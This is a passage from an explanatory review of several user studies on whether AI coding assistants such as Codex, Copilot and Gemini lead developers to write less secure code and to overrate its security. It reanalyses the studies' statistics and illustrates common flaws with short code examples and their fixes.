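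Codex probably made the participants' code less secure, most clearly on encryption. The regression in the paper's first version estimated a large effect there, with the odds of an acceptable answer about a fifth as high with the assistant as without it. But the experiment was too small to estimate the effect precisely, and the data are less conclusive than the abstract suggests.

### What participants believed about their code

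Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, participants with the assistant gave higher ratings on every task. The final paper shows the ratings as a chart, but the first version by Perry and colleagues gives the averages, split by whether the participant's code was secure.

| Task | Insecure code, with assistant | Insecure code, without | Secure code, with assistant | Secure code, without |
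|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.50 | 2.00 | 3.11 | 3.43 |
| Signing | 3.43 | 3.11 | 5.00 | 3.33 |
| Restricted directory | 3.94 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.40 |
| SQL | 2.71 | 2.00 | 3.42 | 2.88 |
| Number with commas (C) | 3.75 | 2.80 | 3.38 | 3.00 |

No signing answer fell into the category "insecure", so the averages for insecure signing code must come from answers that were only partially secure.

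The selection problem described earlier affects every comparison between participants who wrote insecure code. In addition, the control group's average for encryption is based on only two people, and its average for SQL on one.

Participants who wrote insecure code with the AI assistant were not very confident that it was secure. On four tasks, their average rating fell between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". On the SQL task, where the insecure code left a database open to injection, the average was 2.71, slightly towards disagreement.

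Perry and colleagues report no significance test for the differences in belief, and a rough calculation suggests that most would fail one. If ratings in each group typically lie about one point from the average, the averages of 33 and 14 people must differ by about 0.64 points to reach the usual cut-off for significance. On the SQL task, the estimated averages are about 3.1 with the assistant and 2.8 without, a gap less than half as large as required. These estimates combine the averages in the table with the numbers of participants who wrote secure and insecure code, assuming that everyone in those categories answered.

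The assisted group's average ratings were higher on all five tasks, which is harder to dismiss. Five independent coin tosses would all land the same way about 6% of the time, but the task results are not independent, because the same 14 people supplied every rating in the control group. Three or four modest people among them would lower all five averages. Mousavi and colleagues later asked professionals a similar question and found no significant difference between people with and without Copilot.

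The averages contain another pattern, which the paper does not discuss. In the control group, participants who wrote secure code rated their work higher than those who wrote insecure code on all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly. In the assisted group, the order was reversed for the encryption, directory and C tasks. On those tasks, a manager who trusted the more confident developers would have done slightly worse than one who ignored their ratings. With so few people this may be an accident, and nobody tested it either. It is still a better reason for concern than the difference in average confidence, because a team can allow for developers who are all slightly overconfident, but not for ratings that are higher for insecure code.

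### Trust in the assistant

People who had the assistant also rated how much they agreed with the statement "I trusted the AI to produce secure code". On every task, those who gave insecure answers agreed more than those who gave secure ones. Perry and colleagues conclude in the abstract that people who trusted the AI less wrote code with fewer flaws.

The largest differences in trust come from very few people. For signing, Perry and colleagues report an average trust of 1.0 among participants who wrote secure code and 3.53 among the rest, but only one person with the assistant wrote a secure signing function. That person rated their own code as highly as possible for security and the assistant as low as possible for trust. On the directory task the averages were 1.5 and 4.0, and the lower one again comes from a handful of people. The differences were smaller where both groups were larger.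 In the first version, the averages were 3.17 and 3.47 for encryption and 3.0 and 3.6 for SQL.

Even a well-established correlation between distrusting the assistant and writing secure code would not show that distrust makes code more secure, because the same knowledge can lead to both. Someone who knows how signatures work can write a secure function and can also see that the assistant's version is bad. Telling a beginner to be suspicious does not give them that knowledge.

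The participants' comments suggest some reasons for their trust. One was weak at JavaScript and assumed the AI knew more. Another trusted the output because "it used library functions", which is generally a reasonable sign of quality, but not on the signing task, where the library was the problem. Participant 1040 could not remember whether the key had to be prime, but wrote "I'll trust my AI for now" and planned to test the code later.

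### Copying, editing and prompting

The software recorded each time a participant copied Codex's output into the editor. Perry and colleagues found that, on the SQL task, participants without security experience copied 25.3% of the outputs they received, while those with it copied 6.7%. For encryption, the figures were 22.4% and 9.2%. The two groups hardly differed on the signing and directory tasks, and nobody copied any of the C code. The percentages are shares of outputs, so a participant who asked ten times and copied only the last answer counts as copying 10%, even if the submitted program came entirely from Codex.

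For this reason the team also measured the edit distance between each submitted answer and the closest output Codex had produced for that participant. Edit distance is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, and the team adjusted it for length. In the final version, 87% of secure answers were far from any output. A large distance can mean either that the participant repaired the assistant's code or that they ignored it and wrote something else, so this figure doesn't show that editing makes code secure. The insecure answers ranged from near copies to heavy rewrites, so extensive editing didn't guarantee security either.

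Participants sent an average of 4.6 prompts per task, and only 1% of the prompts mentioned security or safety. The paper reports that 4.3% of users wrote such a prompt, which makes sense only as two of all 47 participants, including the 14 who had no assistant. One of the two, Participant 1031, first asked the assistant how to print in C and then asked it to "make this more secure". The other 31 people with the assistant never mentioned security to it, although the instructions had described the problems as security-related.

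Much more often, participants fed the assistant's last answer back to it as the next prompt. The paper's figure of 61.7% uses the same denominator as before, so 29 of the 33 people who could do this did. Participant 1036 did it several times on the signing task and kept the insecure library that Codex had chosen at the start. Perry and colleagues warn that reusing answers this way can repeat or magnify a flaw. Such prompts made up a smaller share of the prompts that led to secure answers.

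Some participants changed the temperature, which controls how varied the model's output is. The default was zero, which makes the model give its most likely continuation. In the encryption task, 70% of the people who never changed the temperature wrote insecure code, compared with 20% of those who did. People who never changed it also wrote insecure code more often in the directory, SQL and C tasks. More varied output may have given people more options to choose from, or confident programmers may be more inclined to change settings. Because participants decided for themselves whether to change the temperature, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

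### The limits of a 2022 experiment

Perry and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limitations. Students are not the main users of these tools, and professionals may know more about security and have better reasons to test their code. The participants worked under a time limit on problems that had no effect on their jobs. The custom interface may have influenced how they used the assistant, and the sample was too small to detect subtler effects. For example, the paper's first version suggested that non-native English speakers did worse with the assistant on encryption, but only at a p-value below 0.1, and the final version leaves the effect of language to larger studies.

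When the paper came out, Neil Perry's advice was narrower than many of the headlines. He told TechCrunch, as SC Magazine reported, that developers should be concerned about using these systems for tasks outside their expertise and should double-check the output even on tasks they are good at.

Nobody can now repeat the experiment with the same model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists two shutdown dates, March 23, 2023 and January 4, 2024, for code-davinci-002, apparently the same model under its official name. The percentages in the table of secure answers come from this discontinued model, whereas current assistants follow instructions, write C, and may well add a prepared statement without being asked.

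Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) later reused the directory task in *HiLDe*, a study of a new interface for code completion. Their version also required reading the file's contents, but they kept the earlier scoring criteria. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which they call a state-of-the-art code model, and chose tasks and prompts that were likely to make it write vulnerable code. Path traversal was among the flaws they expected. A much newer model could evidently still be prompted to make the mistake that Participant 1004 accepted, though a test designed to provoke a flaw does not show how often it occurs in ordinary work.

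Participants ran their code and stopped checking it once it did what the task asked. This part of the experiment depends least on Codex, because that kind of test does not reveal the problems with the path check, the signing library or the missing tag, whichever model wrote the code. The control group of 14 people was too small to show whether an assistant makes people more likely to stop there. Perry and colleagues released their interface and anonymised data so that others could run similar studies, which would need a far larger control group to answer that question.

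## Two experiments that found no clear loss of security

Two other university teams ran similar experiments around the time that Perry and colleagues linked an AI assistant to less secure code, and got more reassuring results. Sandoval and colleagues at New York University had students write a program in C and concluded that an assistant raised the rate of severe flaws by no more than 10%. Asare and colleagues at the University of Waterloo found no significant difference in security between C code written with and without Copilot.

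Both results are mainly about how secure the code was. The New York team did not ask participants how secure they thought their code was, so its experiment did not measure overconfidence. The Waterloo team did ask, but reported the answers only briefly.

### A shopping list in C

The New York experiment had 58 participants, 29 with an assistant and 29 without. All but two were current students. They had two weeks to write a shopping list in C as a linked list, a chain of items in which each item stores the memory address of the next. They had to write 11 functions, for tasks such as adding an item, swapping two items and saving the list to a file. C programmers must manage memory themselves, and a mistake with an address can let an attacker crash a program or take it over. Sandoval and colleagues say they deliberately made the task harder by specifying an unusual interface with several pitfalls.

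The assistant imitated Copilot's inline completion by suggesting a short continuation whenever a student stopped typing for three quarters of a second. The suggestions came from code-cushman-001, a Codex model that the team chose for its speed.

One second-year student accepted a suggestion much like this:

```c
int list_item_to_string(node *head, char *str) {
    sprintf(str, "%d * %s @ $%.2f ea",
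            head->quantity, head->item_name, head->price);
    return EXIT_SUCCESS;
}
```

The function writes a description such as "2 * milk @ $1.50 ea" into memory that another part of the program has reserved. The file that students received gave the maximum length as 100 characters, but `sprintf` doesn't check the length. If a user enters a 300-character item name, the function writes past the end of the reserved memory and overwrites whatever comes next. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take control of the program. The safe version uses `snprintf`, which takes the maximum length as an argument and stops there.

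The student's function passed the basic tests. The same kind of flaw was common in both groups. The team found 26 such flaws in the assisted group's 26 versions of the function that compiled (could be translated into a runnable program), and 16 in the control group's 21.

### Ruling out a 10% increase

*Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a paper on medical statistics, says that people commonly mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of no difference. It cites a review of 88 medical studies that investigated whether treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. Of these, 59 contained this mistake.

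The New York team's non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the assistant raises the rate of severe flaws per line by more than 10%, and the team needs evidence to reject it. A small, noisy study will therefore usually fail this test, whereas in an ordinary test it would usually find no significant difference and seem to show that the assistant is safe.

"Severe" here means the flaw belongs to a type on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. The team could rule out an increase that large among functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite among those that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). In the appendix to their data, Sandoval and colleagues describe the severe-flaw comparisons as statistically significant, but only the first is significant by the usual cut-off of 0.05.

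The comparison that narrowly failed did so because the students varied so much, even though the assisted group's average was 22% lower than the control group's. A rough calculation from the 22% and the p-value suggests that the data could rule out, with 95% confidence, only increases of more than about 12%. The data fit a large improvement at least as well as a small deterioration.

Later papers sometimes omit this distinction. For example, Mousavi and colleagues write that Codex increased critical security bugs "by at most 10%", which sounds as if the New York team observed an increase. The team actually observed a slightly lower rate per line, and 10% was the limit they tested against.

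Even where the test succeeded, the total number of flaws could still be higher with an assistant, because the limit applies only to flaws per line and an assistant can also change how many lines people write.

### More code and more flaws

The assisted students wrote 281 lines on average and the control group wrote 248, so with the same number of flaws per line, the assisted students' code would contain about 13% more flaws. If they had 10% more flaws per line, the largest increase the test allows, their code would contain about 25% more flaws in total.

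The actual counts differ even more. The published totals for functions that compiled are 451 severe flaws with the assistant and 290 without, or roughly 16 and 10 per student. (The rows of the same table add up to 443 and 306, a smaller gap of about 45%.) The rates were similar despite these different totals because the assisted students produced many more functions that compiled, 204 against 139 by the published totals.

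The assistant does not explain the whole difference, because these counts left out code that did not compile. A function that a student gave up on therefore added no flaws, though the control group would presumably have made mistakes in those functions too if they had finished them. Flaws per function is the better measure for a company that will build the shopping list program in any case, and by that measure the assisted group did about 6% worse.

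The total number of flaws matters more to a company that uses an assistant to ship more features with the same staff. In this experiment, each extra function added about two severe flaws. The person who approves the code also has more to read and more flaws to find, even if no individual function has become less secure. In their conference slides, Sandoval and colleagues put the assisted group's productivity gain at 6–10%, although the differences in how much working code the groups produced were not statistically significant.

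### Flaws that nearly everyone made

Looking back in June 2026, Sandoval warned that C "punishes everyone". When most people make many mistakes with or without an assistant, its effect can be hard to detect. The students averaged about 0.15 flaws per line.

Nearly half of the severe flaws were missing checks for null pointers. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and a null pointer holds no usable address. A program that tries to follow one usually crashes. The interface did not guarantee that the pointers it passed to a function were valid, so students had to check every one. Both groups often left out these checks, as did the model when it worked alone. In the table, missing checks account for 158 of the control group's 306 severe flaws and 183 of the assisted group's 443.

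A more dangerous flaw was somewhat more common among the assisted students. When they added an item to the list, they had to store its name, and there are two obvious ways to do this:

```c
new->item_name = item_name;          /* stores the address only */
new->item_name = strdup(item_name);  /* stores a copy of the text */
```

With the first line, the list points to text that belongs to another part of the program. If that part later frees the memory, the list still points there and may read whatever the program has since stored there. This error, called a use-after-free, can sometimes let attackers run their own code. In the two functions that store a name, the team found 52 such flaws in the assisted group's 50 compiled versions and 29 in the control group's 34. In the overall count, each of these flaws has the same weight as a missing null-pointer check.

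The assistant seems to have helped with some functions and hurt with others. The table shows the four functions for which the team marked the difference as statistically significant and the number of flaws differed more than slightly. It gives severe flaws per compiled function, with the number of functions in brackets.

| Function | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Update an item | 3.67 (24) | 2.71 (14) |
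| Add an item | 3.38 (26) | 3.05 (20) |
| Remove duplicates | 0.93 (15) | 1.67 (12) |
| Find the most expensive item | 0.63 (19) | 1.00 (14) |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say how suggestions would affect security on any other task. Sandoval adds that the answer "could flip" for the server side of a website, where injection and login flaws are the main danger. He also notes that a shopping list differs from a payment system, and that code can be no worse than the control group's and still be unsafe.

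### Who wrote the flaws

The team traced the origin of all 564 flaws in the assisted group's code, severe or not. Students had written 63% of them by hand. Another 36% came from the assistant's suggestions, 16% from unchanged suggestions and 20% from edited ones.

The students had also written 60% of the lines by hand, while suggestions made up 34%, so flaws were about equally frequent in both kinds of code. The larger number of flaws in the students' own code therefore does not mean that they were worse programmers than Codex. The team's explanation is that a language model predicts a likely continuation of the code it receives, so its suggestions tend to match the quality of the existing code.

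Knowing who wrote a line also doesn't always show who caused the flaw in it. The team traced the use-after-free mistake through snapshots of each student's file, taken every minute. Of the 24 assisted students whose final code contained the mistake, 17 had first encountered it in a suggestion. One student saw 69 suggestions with the flaw, accepted five and ended up with four instances. Another made the mistake first, then saw five flawed suggestions and accepted none, but still handed in two instances. In that case, the model may have been repeating the student's own error.

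The team summed this up on a slide by writing that users "blindly accept vulnerable suggestions". Some clearly accepted them without fixing the problem, but that does not show what they believed. A student might have checked the suggestion and wrongly judged it safe, never thought about security, or noticed a problem and decided it did not matter for a shopping list. The demographic questionnaire covered experience with C and linked lists, and the data Sandoval and colleagues released contain no ratings of security, so the experiment cannot show what the students believed.

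### Copilot on an easier and a harder problem

Asare and colleagues recruited 25 people (23 students and two professionals). Each had an hour to solve one C problem with Copilot and an hour to solve another without it. The easier problem was to write a sign-in function that checks a user's identifier and password. The harder one was to write a function that carries out the transactions listed in a file and then renames the file. The researchers told everyone, orally and in writing, to write secure code.

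Nineteen of the 25 participants were using Copilot for the first time, five had tried it a few times, and one used it all the time. The results are therefore weak evidence about experienced users, who may have learned which suggestions to distrust or may have stopped checking suggestions.

The researchers looked for 11 types of flaw in the sign-in function and 12 in the transaction function. A solution's score was the percentage of these flaws it avoided. Only solutions that compiled and passed a basic test counted.

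| Average security score | With Copilot | Without |
|---|---|---|
| People who solved both problems | 65.2 | 66.3 |
| Easier problem (sign-in) | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| Harder problem (transactions) | 56.7 | 50.0 |

The first row compares 17 people's scores with Copilot to their own scores without it. Eight scored higher with Copilot and nine without. But 15 of the 17 scored higher on the sign-in function, whether or not they used Copilot for it. Whether someone scored higher with Copilot therefore depended mostly on which problem the researchers had assigned them to solve with it.

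The comparisons within each problem are more informative, but much smaller. Judging from the published scores, the easier problem had 10 solutions written with Copilot and 10 without, and the harder one had 10 with and eight without. Neither difference was close to statistically significant (p = 0.44 and 0.36). On the harder problem, the Copilot solutions contained an average of 5.2 of the 12 flaws, and the others 6.0. With so few solutions and such varied scores, the true difference would have had to be roughly three flaws for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

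The conclusion drawn from the sign-in results depends heavily on the choice of test. Solutions written with Copilot had 2.5 flaws on average, 19% more than the 2.1 in those written without it. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but these figures do not rule out an increase of 10%.

Asare and colleagues emphasise the advantage on the harder problem but acknowledge that it was not statistically significant. Mousavi and colleagues later summarised the finding as "Improved security only for complex tasks", without that qualification. Asare's 2023 thesis, *Security Evaluations of GitHub's Copilot*, reports the same pattern with 21 participants, but it evidently describes the same experiment before the last few people joined, so it is not independent support.

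The Copilot group's whole advantage came from two of the 12 flaws. Four of the 10 Copilot solutions were open to path traversal, the flaw in Stanford's directory task, compared with seven of the eight others. For command injection, in which an attacker's input makes the program run commands on the operating system, the counts were five of 10 and seven of eight. On the remaining 10 flaws, the Copilot solutions averaged 4.3 each and the others 4.25. Copilot could have produced the entire difference by showing several people the same safer way of handling a file name. The researchers could not check this, because participants accepted and edited suggestions in too many ways for each flaw to be traced to its source.

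The researchers suggest a broader explanation, that people facing a hard problem may stop looking for a secure solution and settle for any solution, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions stays the same. Participants edited 17% of the suggestions they accepted on the harder problem, compared with 22% on the easier one. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence about what they were thinking. The researchers also note that, if they are right, Copilot could make things worse for someone who gives security a high priority.

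Neither Copilot nor the instruction to write secure code did much to prevent SQL injection vulnerabilities on the harder problem. Nine of the 10 solutions written with Copilot were vulnerable, as were seven of the eight written without it.

### What the Waterloo participants believed

After each problem, participants rated the security of their solution from 1 ("Not Secure") to 5 ("Totally Secure"), and 58% of these ratings were 4 or 5. Participants were more confident that their code worked, with 82% of correctness ratings at 4 or 5.

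Of the 50 solutions, only one avoided every flaw on the researchers' list, and it did not compile. If a rating of 4 or 5 means "secure" and a single flaw makes code insecure, the belief gap across both conditions is at least 56 percentage points. This definition is strict, since someone who gives a 4 may well expect a few problems to remain. Still, many participants gave fairly high security ratings to code in which the researchers found several flaws.

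It is less clear whether Copilot made this worse. On the harder problem, Asare and colleagues report that people with Copilot were generally more confident in their code's security than people without it. Perry and colleagues found a similar difference at Stanford, but there the more confident group wrote less secure code. At Waterloo, the more confident group also had the higher average score, so its members may have been right to rate their work more highly. On the sign-in function, the Waterloo researchers found no significant relationship between ratings and scores.

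The paper plots the ratings against the scores but gives no average rating for either group and no test of the difference in confidence.

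## Professional developers who misjudged their code with and without Copilot

Most participants in the Stanford, New York and Waterloo experiments were students. Mousavi and colleagues, an Australian team who published their results in July 2026, studied 44 professional developers. Most called their code secure, both with and without Copilot, but none of the code the researchers analysed was fully secure.

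### Two security tasks in Java

The team recruited the developers through Freelancer, a website for contract work, and required at least a year's experience with Java. The developers had two hours for two tasks, one with Copilot and one without, and could search the web during both. The team varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot, so that 22 people did each task with Copilot and 22 did it without. The developers knew that the researchers would judge their code for security as well as correctness. Although the paper is recent, Copilot ran on an older model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

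The easier task was to write a function that opens an encrypted connection to a server. All 44 solutions worked, and people took 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without it.

The harder task was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. The program had to use OAuth, a protocol that lets a program access someone's data with their consent but without their password. With Copilot, 20 of 22 people produced working code, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 in 62 minutes without it. The difference in success rates remained significant after Mousavi and colleagues adjusted for the developers' experience (p = 0.007).

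Every solution analysed contained at least one security mistake, so Copilot doubled the number of OAuth programs that worked but were insecure. This matters even if Copilot made no individual program less secure, because nobody would release programs that didn't work.

### A connection to the wrong server

In the easier task, none of the 44 developers made their program check the name of the server it had reached.

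When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server sends a certificate, a file that links a name such as `shop.example` to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that the computer already trusts, signs the file to vouch for the link. The program needs to check that a trusted authority signed the certificate, and also that the certificate names the server it meant to reach. In outline, the developers wrote something like this:

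```java
SSLSocketFactory factory =
    (SSLSocketFactory) SSLSocketFactory.getDefault();
SSLSocket socket =
    (SSLSocket) factory.createSocket("shop.example", 443);
socket.startHandshake();
```

Java checks the signature here but not the name. Suppose Ana's online shop offers a desktop program built this way, and she uses it on a café's Wi-Fi. The program tries to connect to `shop.example`, but an attacker who controls the Wi-Fi diverts the connection to their own machine, which sends a certificate for `attacker.example`. The certificate is genuine, because the attacker owns that name and obtained the certificate in the ordinary way. Java accepts the certificate because it has a valid signature from a trusted authority.

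The program now has an encrypted connection to the attacker and sends Ana's password through it. The attacker reads the password, opens a second connection to the real shop and passes everything on in both directions. Ana sees her orders as usual.

The remedy is to add three lines before the last line of the function:

```java
SSLParameters params = socket.getSSLParameters();
params.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
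socket.setSSLParameters(params);
```

Java then also compares the name in the certificate with the name the program asked for and refuses the connection if they differ. A developer who tests the function against the right server gets a working connection with or without these lines. To notice the mistake, they would need to test it against a second server with a valid certificate for a different name.

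Java's defaults mattered far more than whether developers used Copilot. Java checks the signature automatically, and only three of the 44 developers replaced that check with code that accepts any certificate, one with Copilot and two without. For this type of connection, Java leaves the name check to the developer, and nobody added it.

Mousavi and colleagues found mostly the same mistakes with and without Copilot on the OAuth task too. After a user gives consent, Google sends the program a short-lived code, which the program exchanges for access to the mailbox. None of the analysed solutions used PKCE, an extra step that makes a stolen code useless to anyone but the program that requested it. None used the `state` value either, a random number that lets the program detect replies to requests it did not make. The only type of mistake found in just one group was sending data over an unencrypted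 connection, which two people without Copilot did.

### Asking Copilot for a security review

Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in a prompt to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer contained all three types of mistake that the researchers found on the connection task, including code that accepts any certificate. Copilot corrected the certificate mistake when the developer asked it to double-check the security. The other developer asked for a security review of working OAuth code and received several recommendations, including one about storing credentials safely, but stopped without fixing the existing mistakes.

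Mousavi and colleagues then tested what would have happened if more people had asked about security. They reopened the 38 chat sessions that were still available and added one more prompt to each: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices".

On the connection task, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases where the code used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify a version. It also fixed the one case where the code accepted any certificate. It added the missing name check in only 42% of cases, and in 45% of the rest it recommended the check without adding it. These percentages are consistent with a total of 19 solutions, where Copilot added the check in eight, only recommended it in five and did neither in six.

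The prompt helped less on the OAuth task. Copilot recommended storing passwords and access tokens more safely, but some of its suggestions, such as using hidden files, were inadequate. It did not mention PKCE or the `state` value.

Asking Copilot for a review takes little effort and would have prevented some serious mistakes. But a developer who saw Copilot fix the protocol version might reasonably conclude that it had dealt with the security problems, even though the program could still connect to an attacker's server. The researchers tested these reviews after the sessions, so they could not see whether developers would have kept the changes or how the review would have affected their confidence.

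### Equal confidence with and without Copilot

After each task, the developers rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. The table shows numbers of people, calculated from the published percentages.

| "I believe that I solved this task securely" | Connection, with Copilot | Connection, without | OAuth, with Copilot | OAuth, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 14 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
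| Neutral | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Developers using Copilot were less likely to rate their code as secure on the connection task (64% against 77% without it) and more likely to on the OAuth task (77% against 64%). Across both tasks, developers rated their code as secure in 31 of 44 cases in each condition. If unfinished OAuth solutions count as not secure, the belief gap is 70 percentage points both with and without Copilot.

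Far more people with Copilot had working code on the OAuth task. This may explain the result, since someone whose program does not run has an obvious reason not to call it secure. Mousavi and colleagues did not test this explanation. On the connection task, where everyone's code worked, Copilot users were no more confident than the others.

Developers said outright that their code was insecure in three of 44 ratings with Copilot and eight of 44 without it. The researchers found no significant effect of Copilot on the ratings, and a difference this size is quite likely to arise by chance (p is about 0.2 in a rough test that ignores that the same people gave both sets of ratings).

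Although the totals are equal, 44 ratings in each condition are too few to rule out that Copilot raises or lowers the share of developers who call their code secure by up to about 19 percentage points. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that professionals misjudge this kind of code even when they write it without AI.

### Whether the standard was too strict

One could object that these developers look overconfident only because the researchers required perfect code. If nobody could meet that standard, everyone who agreed that their code was secure would be counted as wrong.

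Parts of the researchers' list support this objection. The researchers counted a protocol mistake in 37 of the 44 connections because the code either requested an outdated version of the protocol or didn't specify a version. Current versions of Java disable the outdated versions by default, so code that specifies no version may be safe in practice. The OAuth list includes storing the program's secret key on the user's computer, but a desktop program can hardly keep a secret from the computer's owner, wherever the developer puts it.

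The missing name check is much more serious because it lets a stranger on the network read everything that the encryption was meant to protect. Even if every other mistake were ignored, all 44 connections would still be insecure, yet 31 of the developers who wrote them had called them secure.

When every solution fails the strict standard, researchers cannot tell whether developers rate better code higher than worse code.

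Graded scoring avoids some of these problems. Jost and colleagues used a five-point security score and asked participants to rate their own solution from 1 ("Not Secure") to 7 ("Totally Secure"). The table also shows both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average security score (0 to 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Average own rating (1 to 7) | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
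| Score, converted to 0–100 | 36.2 | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| Own rating, converted to 0–100 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 74.7 |

People with Gemini rated their code slightly higher, but their scores were higher too. On a common scale, the gap between the average self-rating and the average score is about 34 points without AI and 30 with paid Gemini. This comparison is crude because a self-rating of 5 out of 7 is not a prediction about five particular checks. The scores also cover only working solutions, and Jost and colleagues report no significance test for the self-ratings. Still, these averages don't suggest that Gemini made people more overconfident.

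Participants with security experience scored slightly lower than those without it (1.95 versus 2.20), and the researchers suggest that these participants were less careful because they were confident in their skills. The difference was not significant, and the paper does not compare how the two groups rated their code, so it offers no direct evidence for this explanation.

### Why the experiments disagree

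The table compares the four experiments described in most detail so far, and adds the one by Jost and colleagues because it also measured both developers' code and their beliefs about it. Dates are for the first published versions.

| Experiment | Model | People | Task and time | Security instruction | Belief about own code | Result with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues, 2022 | code-cushman-001 | 58, nearly all students | Shopping list in C, two weeks | None reported | Not measured | Severe flaws per line at most 10% higher in functions that compiled |
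| Perry and colleagues, 2022 | codex-davinci-002 | 47, mostly students | Six short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, two hours | Told that the problems were security-related | Measured | Fewer secure answers on four of five tasks, higher self-ratings on all five |
| Asare and colleagues, 2023 | Copilot, based on Codex | 25, mostly students | Two problems in C, one hour each | Told to write secure code | Measured | No significant difference in security, more confidence on the harder problem |
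| Jost and colleagues, March 2026 | Gemini, free and paid | 159, mostly freelance or company developers | Website log-in and link list in Python, up to two days | Told to pay attention to security | Measured | No significant difference in security, slightly higher self-ratings |
| Mousavi and colleagues, July 2026 | Copilot with GPT-4o | 44 professionals | Two tasks in Java, two hours | Told that security would be judged | Measured | No fully secure solution and equal confidence, with or without Copilot |

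Egli and Balebako argue that findings about the security of AI-generated code often conflict because researchers use inconsistent methods and contexts. The table shows that many things changed at once, so it is hard to single out one cause.

Programming language fits the newer results poorly as an explanation for why experiments disagree about the security of AI-assisted code. It looked like a good explanation in 2023 because Perry and colleagues had found less secure code with AI in Python and JavaScript but a tie in C, and the two more reassuring experiments used only C. Jost and colleagues later used Python and found no loss of security. Of the working solutions written without AI, 21% were open to SQL injection, compared with 7% for free Gemini and 14% for the paid version.

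The quality of the model cannot explain the whole pattern of results. A better model could make people's code more secure, and both experiments with newer models found no clear harm. But the New York experiment also found no clear harm, and Perry and colleagues describe the model it used as less powerful than their own.

Newer tools have not made generated code safe. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the publicly deployed applications it examined, which people had built largely by describing what they wanted to an AI tool. The figure has no comparison with human-written code, so it does not show whether the same people would have written safer applications themselves.

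The time allowed could also matter. The Stanford participants spent an average of 11 to 14 minutes on each task except the one in C, while the New York students had two weeks. Someone in a hurry may accept a suggestion without reading it closely. But time pressure also affects the control group, so it explains a difference between the groups only if it makes people rely more on the assistant. None of the five teams tested this by varying the time limit.

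In the Java experiment, Copilot users made each type of mistake about as often as the other participants, or slightly less often. The all-or-nothing scoring, which can hide differences between groups, therefore does not seem to have hidden any harm from Copilot.

The security instructions also varied, though a general reminder does not make people write secure code. *The AI Tool Can't Make It Any Worse* (2026) tested instructions more directly by asking 21 students and 80 freelancers to write password-storage code, with or without AI and with or without security instructions. Many participants relied on generated code and put convenience first, but explicit instructions could make them pay more attention to security. Differences in wording may therefore explain part of the disagreement, although the Stanford participants also knew their tasks concerned security.

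### How large an effect the Stanford experiment could detect

Small samples explain much of the apparent conflict. An experiment with 33 people in one group and 14 in the other has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is very large.

A standard approximation shows how large. It converts each proportion *p* into an angle, 2 × arcsin(√*p*), because the random error in the angle hardly depends on *p*. For 80% power at the usual 0.05 cut-off, the angles for the two groups must differ by at least

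2.80 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors needed for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to reach it in 80% of experiments. For groups of 33 and 14, the formula gives 0.89.

Suppose 20% of people with an assistant write secure code, which corresponds to an angle of 0.93. Adding 0.89 gives 1.82, so the experiment would have 80% power only if about 62% of people without the assistant wrote secure code. If the true figure were 40%, the assistant would halve the share of people who write secure code, but the experiment would fail to detect this about seven times in ten. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 80 people in each group.

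Small experiments can also exaggerate the effects they detect. With these group sizes, if 20% of the assisted group's code is secure, the difference is statistically significant only when the control group's figure is about 49% or higher. If the control group's true figure is 40%, every experiment that finds a significant difference with the assisted group at 20% overstates the harm.

Mousavi and colleagues had only 22 people in each condition. With that sample size, they had an 80% chance of detecting an increase in confidence on the OAuth task only if Copilot raised the share who called their code secure from 64% to about 95%. They could easily have missed a smaller increase that would still matter to a software company.

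Chance probably does not explain the whole difference. In the pooled analysis by Perry and colleagues, the odds of a secure answer with the assistant were about 0.53 times the odds without it, and the reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 1.02. For paid Gemini, Jost and colleagues estimated that the odds of passing a security check were 1.54 times those without AI, with an interval of 1.06 to 2.25 before correction for comparing several groups. The two studies measure security differently, and Perry's interval is probably too narrow because the analysis treats five answers from the same person as independent. Still, the intervals do not overlap, which suggests that the combination of model, task and people changed the effect.

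The newer model is a plausible reason. Gemini's largest advantages were in password storage and SQL injection, where well-known safe methods exist and a model only has to suggest them. To test this properly, researchers would have to give similar developers the same tasks with an old model, a new model and no model.

### Evidence on coding agents

All five experiments tested completion or chat tools. As of December 2026, no published controlled experiment appears to have compared developers using a coding agent with developers using no AI on both the security of their code and how secure they believed it was.

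*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) comes closest to examining what developers think. It combined interviews with professional software engineers and sessions in which they thought aloud while using an agent. The engineers' attention to security shifted from writing code to reviewing it, and years of experience did not reliably predict how well they handled security. The study had no group working without an agent, so it cannot show how much of any misjudgement comes from the agent.

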